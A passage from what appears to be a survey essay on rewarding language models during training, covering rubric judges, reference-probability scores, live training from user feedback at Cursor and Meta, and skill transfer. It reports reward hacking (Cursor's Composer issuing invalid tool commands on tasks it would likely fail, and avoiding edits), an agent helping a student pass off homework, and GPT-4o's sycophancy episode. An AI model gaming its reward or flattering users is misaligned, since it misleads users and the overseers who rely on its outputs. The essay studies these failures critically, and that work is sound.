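Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question x a rubric of k criteria with weights w. A judge model decides whether the response y meets criterion j, which sets c_j to 1 or 0, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies four of the seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

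| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the usual formula | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 12/17 = 0.71 |

The exact-match check used for mathematics is a rubric with one criterion, "the final answer matches the known one", so the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Longer rubrics give partial credit to imperfect answers.

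The sum can also hide a serious mistake. Answer A earns nearly half the marks even though it would give the patient five times the recommended dose. One remedy is to allow negative weights, as *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does, dividing by the positive weights only. Adding the criterion "recommends the full amount at once" with a weight of −5 would then cut answer A's score to 3/17, or 0.18. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) weight all points equally and have the judge mark each one as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). Under that scheme, answer A would score 0.25 and answer B 0.75.

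*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which sets the whole score to zero if a response fails any criterion marked as essential. Answer A would score zero, but so would answer B, because the original rubric also marks the formula as essential. How sensible the rule is therefore depends on which criteria people mark as essential.

### Ratings and comparisons

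A developer can also ask the judge for an overall rating, say from 1 to 10, and rescale it to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with and without giving the judge a rubric. With the rubric, a single rating worked better overall than the weighted sum.

A judge model's ratings are unreliable without a rubric or a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that the same judge often gave the same response different ratings on different runs. The judges were also too generous, since most responses look good on their own. If eight answers to a prompt all get 8 out of 10, the ratings don't show which ones to reinforce.

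Comparing answers with each other avoids this. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models to write, prefers comparisons because a mark such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed point of reference. Motwani and colleagues turn comparisons into a score by counting wins. For a group of G responses, let y_{i≻j} be 1 if the judge prefers response i to response j, and 0 otherwise. The score of response i is

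$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{i\succ j},$$

so a story that beats five of its seven rivals scores 0.71. If every comparison has one winner, the average score in a group is always one half, however good the stories become. The score can't reach a ceiling the way ratings can, but it also doesn't show whether the whole group is any good.

Eight responses make 28 pairs, so judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for a single question. Zhu and colleagues reduce this number by using comparisons only when all eight responses have the same rubric score. They run the judge on each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a preference only if both verdicts agree. This produced a usable preference for only 120 of about 3,400 pairs.

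### How probable the reference answer is

For questions with a known answer that people can word in many ways, a developer can do without a judge. The model in training writes its reasoning z, and the training software then computes the probability that the model would go on to write the reference answer y*. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which calls its method VeriFree, uses this probability as the score:

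$$R(z)=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,$$

where p_t is the probability of the t-th of the answer's T tokens, given everything before it. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. If there is only one correct wording, this score equals the average an exact-match check would give if the model answered many times after the same reasoning, because the chance of a match is exactly the probability of that wording.

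Multiplying the token probabilities gives low scores to long answers and unusual words. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.9 and one with 0.1. The product is about 0.04. *RLPR* (2025) uses the average of the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.82. That seems fairer if the improbable token is an odd adjective, but much too high if it is the date the question asked for.

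*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that RLPR's score nevertheless agreed well with human labels on general questions. It ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model used as a checker and 61% for a fixed rule. Such scores still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) tries to fix this by having the model write its own answer first, then measuring how probable the reference answer becomes. An answer with the same meaning but different wording should make the reference answer more probable.

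All these versions need a reference answer, and they suit questions where good answers resemble one another. They suit essay questions less well, because one good essay on the causes of a war doesn't make the exact wording of another probable.

### A scoring function for each question

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model choose the scoring method, since each method suits some tasks and not others. The system's library of scoring tools starts with one general reward model. For each question, an agent running on GPT-5 looks at the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether any tool in the library fits. If none does, it makes one. It may write a script that extracts the final number and compares it with the reference for a mathematics problem, or one that runs the code on test cases for a programming problem. For conversation, it searches the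 model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model, downloads it and wraps it as a tool. New tools must pass a check before they enter the library.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 11,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. With RLAR, its average over nine benchmarks rose from 29.1 to 47.2. The same model reached 45.9 when GPT-5 rated every response directly, and 44.4 with scoring functions that the researchers picked by hand for each subject. RLAR also used about a fifth as many GPT-5 tokens as direct rating, because it can reuse the tools it makes.

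However, mathematics accounts for about four-fifths of the gain, and people could already check it automatically. In conversation, where they couldn't, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.7 to 74.8, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 69.0 to 67.0. RLAR is therefore good evidence that a model can pick and write routine checks, but weak evidence that it can devise a good score where none exists. RLAR also relies on reward model makers' descriptions of their own products, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge somebody could exploit.

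### Gains in medicine, science and writing

Training with judge models has improved language models on several kinds of work that have no automatic check. How much an improvement means depends on who or what graded the final results, since the model may only have learned to produce what its training judge scores highly.

| Study and subject | Starting model | Training material | Judge in training | Final marking | Result |
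|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,500 health conversations | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 35.9%, against 23.9% when trained on plain ratings |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20,000 questions | GPT-4o mini | Multiple-choice key | Up to 7% better (relative) than with plain ratings |
| Zhu and colleagues, medicine | Qwen3-4B | 5,166 prompts, mostly medical | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 6.3 → 39.0 |
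| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Qwen3-4B | The model's own stories | Copy of the starting model | Three professional annotators | Preferred to the starting model 70.5% of the time |
| Goel and colleagues, research plans | Qwen3-30B | 6,872 goals from published papers | Copy of the starting model | 25 human experts | Preferred to the starting model 70% of the time |

The two results marked by humans are the most convincing. In the fiction study, each annotator compared 500 pairs of stories. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model, so the model wasn't learning from a stronger one. Motwani and colleagues also added the rubric's criteria one at a time, every 100 steps, and gave the newest one half of the total weight. On a separate fiction test marked by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat its starting model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model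 trained on the full rubric from the beginning.

The size of the gain still depended on the grader. On another writing benchmark, the model's rubric score rose from 45.4 to 50.1 after training when GPT-5.2 graded it, but fell from 40.8 to 40.0 when Claude Opus 4.5 did. Yet Claude chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans for research goals, which is closer to the fuzzy tasks of AI research. A copy of the starting model graded each plan against ten criteria that the model in training could not see. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 new goals. They judged the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to succeed, and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. But they also found the plans more complicated,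 and the trained model won only 36% of the comparisons on feasibility and 44% on how clear the plan was to carry out.

Zhu and colleagues report the largest gain on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations with criteria written by physicians. But on five multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, the same model's scores changed by between −4.6 and +3.5 points. It also slightly outscored GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench-Hard, 39.0 to 37.7, although GPT-5 Mini was far ahead on four of the five knowledge tests. Training most likely taught the model to cover the points a physician would look for, such as warnings and missing details, without teaching it much medicine. That could still help a patient, but the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 87.3 to 74.7.

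In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. Their science test avoided this problem by using an answer key, and the gain there was much smaller. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the judge alone.

### What people still write

In these studies, people directly or indirectly supplied most of the standards that models used to judge work. Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of reducing that human input. Training on criteria written by people gave a score of 34.8% on the held-out health conversations. Training on criteria that a model wrote after reading a reference answer gave 35.9%, but the score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote them without the reference answer. The model could replace the people who wrote the criteria,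 but it did worse without the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

Goel and colleagues drew their grading criteria from published papers. One model read each paper and extracted a research goal and draft criteria, and another kept the ten best criteria. Experts later rated 84% of these as necessary for a good plan. No human wrote a rubric for any of the 6,872 goals, but scientists had already done the research and explained what mattered in it. The researchers also wrote seven general guidelines, limited plans to 750 words, and told the grader, which had been too lenient, to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it. In a test on a smaller model, removing the general guidelines cut the score from 29.7% to 19.8%, and removing the goal-specific criteria cut it to 20.9%.

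In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) favor general health criteria that apply to many questions, because writing criteria for every question is expensive. The evidence on how well general criteria work is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues got poor results from one generic list, because it missed what particular questions required. Motwani and colleagues improved HealthBench scores by 14.6% with 13 general criteria, compared with 13.5% using separate criteria for each question. However, they had drawn up the 13 by studying the benchmark's own rubrics, so their model was trained toward much of what the test would reward.

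*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can fail when it writes the criteria unaided. Broad questions lead to vague criteria, and crude attempts to narrow the questions introduce made-up references that no judge can verify, so every response fails. The paper proposes rewriting the question and the criteria together. Zhu and colleagues instead had three models from different companies write criteria independently, and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts rated 99% of the resulting criteria as clinically relevant, against about 86% for criteria from a single model. The experts' check covered only 17 questions, and three models can still make the same mistake.

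Some methods now revise the criteria during training, but they also start from human choices. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with physicians' criteria for health questions and a template of six criteria for questions about research abstracts. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that such methods mostly do not revise the procedure that turns criteria into a score, so a person still decides, for example, whether an answer with a wrong dose loses a few marks or all of them.

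Judge models therefore still depend on hand-written text, but people write the instructions from which a model produces thousands of tests, instead of writing a test for each task. This saves a great deal of labour and makes it possible to train models on new kinds of work, but a poor instruction affects every task at once. *Checking the Checkers* separates two kinds of error. A judge may misapply a criterion, or the criterion itself may be wrong, and a better judge fixes only the first kind.

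Rubrics seem well suited to addressing the shortfall in code quality that METR measured, because missing documentation and ignored conventions are easy to write down as criteria. None of these studies trained a model with such rubrics and then tested whether maintainers would merge its code.

### Whether a judge can reward what it cannot recognise

The main objection is that a judge can bring a model up to the judge's own level of understanding but not beyond it. If the judge can't distinguish an excellent plan from a merely good one, both get the same score, and training doesn't push the model towards the excellent one. If the judge scores the worse plan higher, training makes the model worse.

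*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence for the objection. In the study, 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging them, though solving ability made little difference on the easiest problems. The judges often rejected correct solutions to hard problems, and they missed more of the mistakes made by strong models than of those made by weak ones. This is a problem for training, because a fixed judge will miss more of a model's mistakes as the model improves.

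Giving the judge the right answer does not always help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told judges to mark by them, but many relied on their prior beliefs instead. The same habit would cause grading errors when the reference is right and the judge's belief is wrong, which is when a reference is most needed.

One reply is that judging work is easier than producing it, even at the limit of a model's ability. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked every step in models' solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and three models then checked their own steps. Each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of its steps than it had got right. A judge that approved every step would have agreed only on the correct ones, so the models' objections must have been right more often than wrong. This shows a real advantage for judging,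 though doing better than a judge that approves everything is a weak test.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that a checker with 117 billion parameters could pick good answers from those of much smaller models, but the small models could not usefully pick from their own. Each small model was less than twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If half the answers were right to begin with, an approved answer had less than a two in three chance of being right.

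Copies of the starting model may have been able to train better writers and planners partly because training needs a less accurate judge than selection does. A judge that picks the better of two answers only 55% of the time is nearly useless for choosing one, but over a thousand pairs it pushes the model in the right direction about 550 times and in the wrong direction about 450 times. This works only if the errors are random. Goel and colleagues' grader consistently missed needless complexity, and the plans became more complex. Their grader also had an advantage over the model it trained, because it was given criteria taken from the finished paper.

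A second reply is to limit what the judge model has to assess. Yu and colleagues train models to answer questions about images, and they split each rubric into items that a program can check and items that it can't. For the checkable items, a language model only extracts a value from the response, such as a time, without seeing the right answer, and a program compares the two. A judge model handles the rest. On three training sets, models trained this way scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than models trained on the final answer alone. The gains are modest, and the method suits qualities that can be assessed separately. It is less suited to something like a research plan, which can meet all ten of its criteria and still not be worth a year's work.

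Developers can also give judges tools, so that they need not rely only on what they learned in training. RLAR's scripts run code to check whether it works, and mathematics and coding scores dropped sharply when Feng and colleagues removed the scripts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search for facts and common mistakes before it writes the criteria, which can add knowledge that neither the judge nor the model in training had. With search, the 8-billion-parameter model could write criteria for its own training, and its best overall results came in the third round.

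Tools and smaller checks help most when a judge lacks a fact or has too much to assess at once, and less when the quality of the work depends on what happens afterwards. Nobody carried out the research plans that the experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred, so even the experts were predicting which would succeed. A judge assessing a business strategy or career advice has the same difficulty, and a more detailed rubric would not include the outcome.

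## The view that models should learn from real use

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, the researcher behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that models should learn from the actual consequences of their actions. They object that most rewards for language models rest on human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. The raters' understanding then limits the model, because it cannot discover a strategy that they undervalue. If somebody carried out a research plan, for example, a developer could train a model on the result instead of on an expert's prediction of it.

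### Consequences instead of advance judgement

Silver and Sutton want models to learn from *grounded rewards*, signals that arise from the environment after the model has acted. An expert can grade a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would depend on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty. People can still supply the reward, as long as they report an effect of what the model did. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

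To decide which signals count, Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that takes the user's goal and the available measurements as input and outputs one number. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later reports of satisfaction would adjust the combination. People would not have to write criteria for each task, though designers would still choose what the system can measure. Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal and report no experiments to support it.

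Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But a proof checker gives exact verdicts and allows unlimited attempts, so AlphaProof shows the value of practising against a good check rather than of learning in the outside world. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round reported at around $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

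A more practical argument is that users bring tasks that builders would not think to prepare. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much requests differ in meaning, on a scale where identical requests score 0. Requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, averaged 0.865, only slightly above the more varied of two standard sets of annotated feedback, which scored 0.848 and 0.751. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, gives a stronger reason. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that model developers find it much harder to imitate a programmer than to imitate the programmer's computer, which they can do quite well.

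### Turning logged work into tasks

The smallest change to current practice is to record real work and rebuild it as an offline task. The user's request and files become the starting state, and the model can attempt the job as often as the developer likes. Barber and Denain name Cursor as a company that can build training tasks from its users' data. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of an interactive session and restores it later as a training environment. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, uses it for sessions in which agents build environments, but a snapshot of a consenting user's project could be used the same way.

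The restored task still needs a score. If the programmer eventually fixed the bug and wrote a test, that test can provide the score. For ordinary conversation, Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 responses to each logged request. A reward model scored the responses using a summary of that user's long-term preferences, and training favoured the best response over the worst. Ten people then compared answers to 50 messages each, and preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 74.0% of the time.

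The requests and preferences here came from users, but the score still came from a general reward model. Jin and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests with a score that ignored who was asking. That model did about as well as the personalized one on two standard tests of instruction following but scored 8.3 points lower on fitting the individual user, which suggests that the personalized model mostly learned users' tastes from the added information.

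### Updating a model from what users accept

Cursor goes further and trains on its users' reactions directly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the scoring with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected score for showing it is

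$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Making a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual rule also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The reward comes from the programmer's key press instead of a unit test, but Cursor still decides how confident the model must be before it interrupts the programmer with a suggestion. RLinf made another such decision in its open-source imitation. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if they were reading it carefully.

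The policy gradient is an average over the current model's own attempts, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect new attempts. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. The Tab model released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

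In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming requests. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into scores, updates the weights, checks the new version on benchmarks and releases it. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They say that the signal is noisy and that progress takes large batches of data.

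The rules that turned behaviour into scores also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since users cannot reject code that it never wrote. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

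Live feedback has not replaced prepared environments, even at Cursor, which credited Composer 2.5 partly to more advanced environments (Chowdhry, 2026, *Cursor*). GitHub chose a designed grader over live acceptances when it used reinforcement learning to improve Copilot's edit suggestions.

### Reading the next message as a correction

A user's reply often explains what went wrong, which a yes-or-no key press cannot do. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat. It labeled 26.5% as renewed attempts that contained some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and only 1.25% as expressing praise. A developer can score such replies crudely by looking for keywords. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a point for words like "incorrect" and "redo" and adds up to a point for "thanks" or "continue", then uses the result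 to update a profile of the user.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, extract much more from a reply. They show the model the user's next message in advance and compute how probable each token of the original response has now become. Let p_i be the probability of token i without that message and q_i its probability with it. The token gets the advantage

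$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they wanted only one word. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the model saw the complaint and 0.03 after. Its advantage is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes it much less likely. "YES" itself might go from 0.8 to 0.9, for an advantage of about +0.12. The method penalises the superfluous words but not the right answer, whereas a single score would treat them all alike. The method also needs only one attempt.

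They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
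| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| General reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most disappear without the selection, which kept only about 3% of WildChat. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding. Still, nobody wrote a criterion or labelled an answer for this training. The responses came from older ChatGPT models, and training Qwen3-4B only to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The useful information must therefore have been in the users' replies.

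*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to turn users' replies into training signals. The judge scores the agent's previous action +1, 0 or −1 based on each reply. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written with that hint. The method was tested with three simulated users, which were language models with simple, fixed demands, such as grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The agent adapted to their preferences after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. Real people may be harder to adapt to because their preferences change.

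Jin and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer in response to the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. This improved its score in simulated user evaluations by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites and other bad data, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton's argument because the method worked well only when a model trained on earlier human judgements selected the corrections to learn from.

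### Clicks, experiments and profits

The largest test of training on outside results comes from advertising. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used clicks to train the model behind a Meta tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. Facebook had records of ads that differed only in wording. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of these ads to predict which wording drew more clicks per view, then trained the language model against it.

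For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or one trained to imitate selected ads. Those with the click-trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view (p = 0.03) and created 18.5% more ad variations. This is better evidence than most studies of scored training provide, because it comes from a randomised trial that measured how real people behaved.

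People still made several choices about the reward. Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length because the model's ads were getting too long. They also rewarded clicks, although advertisers mostly want sales, because sales are too rare to give a clear signal. Estimating a rate p with a standard error of about 5% of its value takes roughly 400(1 − p)/p views. That is about 40,000 views if 1% of viewers click, and about 800,000 if 0.05% buy something. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) rewards the improvement in clicks over a human-written ad for the same item.

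Laboratory experiments could provide rewards that depend even less on opinion. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, an abstract for a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the venture capitalist Zhan argues that simulated environments are limited by the people who build them and that the lasting signal "comes from the world itself". His examples include Periodic Labs, a start-up that plans to discover materials using experimentally verified rewards. He offers no results. Even if experiments could measure a material's strength perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much strength matters compared with cost or toxicity.

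Silver and Sutton also list profit and stock prices among the possible rewards. A model that ran a company to maximize quarterly profit would get four rewards a year, each affected by interest rates, competitors and luck as well as the model's decisions.

### Slow feedback and unrepeatable actions

Users respond to a Tab suggestion within seconds, and usually to Composer's work within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents on longer jobs to get feedback only every few hours or less often, but they think it will be clearer because the user will be assessing a finished result. This argument is reasonable for programming but weaker for career advice, where the result may take a year. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release over 1,700 newer versions in that time, and it reports that training on an older version's attempts adds difficulties.

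Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials take time, and they see a safety benefit in this, since slow experiments may act as a "natural brake" on AI systems improving themselves. To deal with slow feedback, they propose a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action, such as how a recommendation will change someone's sleep. The agent plans with these predictions and corrects them as results arrive. Until then, it is again judging actions before their consequences are known, although the results can expose its errors.

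When a long job fails, it is also hard to tell which action was responsible. Kleine Buening and colleagues address this problem within a single response. For longer jobs, Wang and colleagues used a judge model to score each step based on the tool output that followed it, then added these scores to the score for the final result. This raised performance over scoring the final result alone, from 0.19 to 0.25 on mathematics with tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 on computer tasks, though the agent had trained on those computer tasks. Step scores help when an error message appears straight after the mistake, but they are less likely to identify a bad design decision that causes trouble many steps later.

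Each real action also happens only once, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Cursor handles this for Tab by averaging over a huge number of different situations. Meta used the reward model in place of Facebook's users, so that the language model could try many wordings of the same ad. The reward model then has to score ads that nobody has seen, and its mistakes can't be detected until the next live test.

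When a model learns by trial and error on real users, some of them are exposed to its mistakes. A programmer loses a second to an unwanted code suggestion, so Cursor can tolerate many of them. A hospital could not let a model experiment with doses in the same way.

### Private data and missing tasks

The most useful records are often those their owners guard most closely, such as contracts, patient files and private code. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that training on user interactions requires transparency, consent and proper governance. OpenClaw-RL sends the agent's interactions from the user's device to the training server over a confidential connection, but whoever runs the server still receives them.

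Simulated users avoid the problem. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with them and found that the improvement carried over to real users in some evaluations. Cursor also considers simulated users promising, but notes that they inevitably introduce errors about how people behave, and live training was meant to remove those errors.

Real users also determine which tasks a model trains on, and they mostly ask for things they expect it to do. If it keeps failing at something, they stop asking, and it gets no more training on that task. Jin and colleagues expect people to ask for different things as models improve. They also found that data from 1,268 users trained a better model than the same amount from ten. A wide user base helps less with work that hardly anyone does, such as deciding how to run a very large AI experiment. For that, Greenblatt suggested to Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies could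 do a little training on their own full-scale experiments.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Users can like an answer that is bad for them. One simulated user in OpenClaw-RL is a student who wants homework answers that do not look AI-written. The agent learned to provide them within a dozen sessions, although the student learned nothing from them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also steer a continually learning model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method cannot distinguish such feedback from honest feedback.

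The best-known failure of this sort came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

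OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

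$$0.2\,(1-w)-0.4\,w=0.2-0.6\,w.$$

Once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, training favours flattery, although the primary signal still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

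OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It also suspects that other changes in the update contributed, and says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, so the thumbs data may not have caused the problem alone. The episode still shows that an A/B test can miss the same problems as the reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

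Defenders of live training can point out that real use exposed within three days what the prepared tests had missed. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that each trick Composer finds works like a bug report, because people trying to get work done will not put up with it. This argument is convincing when the code crashes, but less convincing when the model flatters its users, since someone who enjoys being told that a bad business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain.

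Silver and Sutton could also reply that a thumbs-up is not the kind of reward they had in mind, since it records a first impression rather than what happened when the user followed the advice. OpenAI partly agrees in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, where it blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would be an improvement, though a person can remain satisfied for years with advice that cost them money.

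OpenAI's other changes gave more influence to judgements made before release. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when the A/B tests look good.

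## Whether skills carry over to tasks nobody scored

Test suites, judge models and users' reactions can each score work that the others can't, but none of them can score some work, including much of what a diplomat or a chief executive does. Models can improve at such work only if practice at other tasks carries over to it. Researchers disagree about how much it does, and most of the relevant experiments have used small models and short tasks.

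### Learning on the job

In an August 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt said that carry-over already bridges much of the gap between training environments and real use, and that he expects more varied environments to take it much further. He thinks a model would learn a general skill of picking up new jobs quickly if it were trained in a great many environments where it had to work out what was going on, manage limited resources and live with the results of its mistakes. In his view, it could then start at the chipmaker TSMC without having practised chipmaking, and learn there through something like a scaled-up version of *in-context learning*, in which a model uses information it has just read without any change to its weights.

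He sees early signs of this in how quickly models come to understand a large, unfamiliar codebase. He estimates that in an hour a current model can match a person who has studied the code for a few weeks, whereas Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet matched perhaps a day's study. The model's understanding then levels off below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. These are impressions, and they come from programming, which developers train models on heavily.

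Patel doubts that general ability carries over so well to unfamiliar fields. He said that the very smart people he knows are not that effective in fields they don't understand well, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow. But Patel's point was that models lack experience, and the fast learner would be gaining it through practice.

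Greenblatt also cites past progress, and struggles to name any hard-to-check work at which models have not improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos. He doesn't claim that Mythos beats good professionals at such work, and he expects models to remain better at some kinds of work than others. Patel made a distinction even within mathematics, where by August models had settled specific conjectures but had not produced anything like the founding of group theory. Greenblatt saw a continuum, with models already producing small new ideas and moving toward larger ones.

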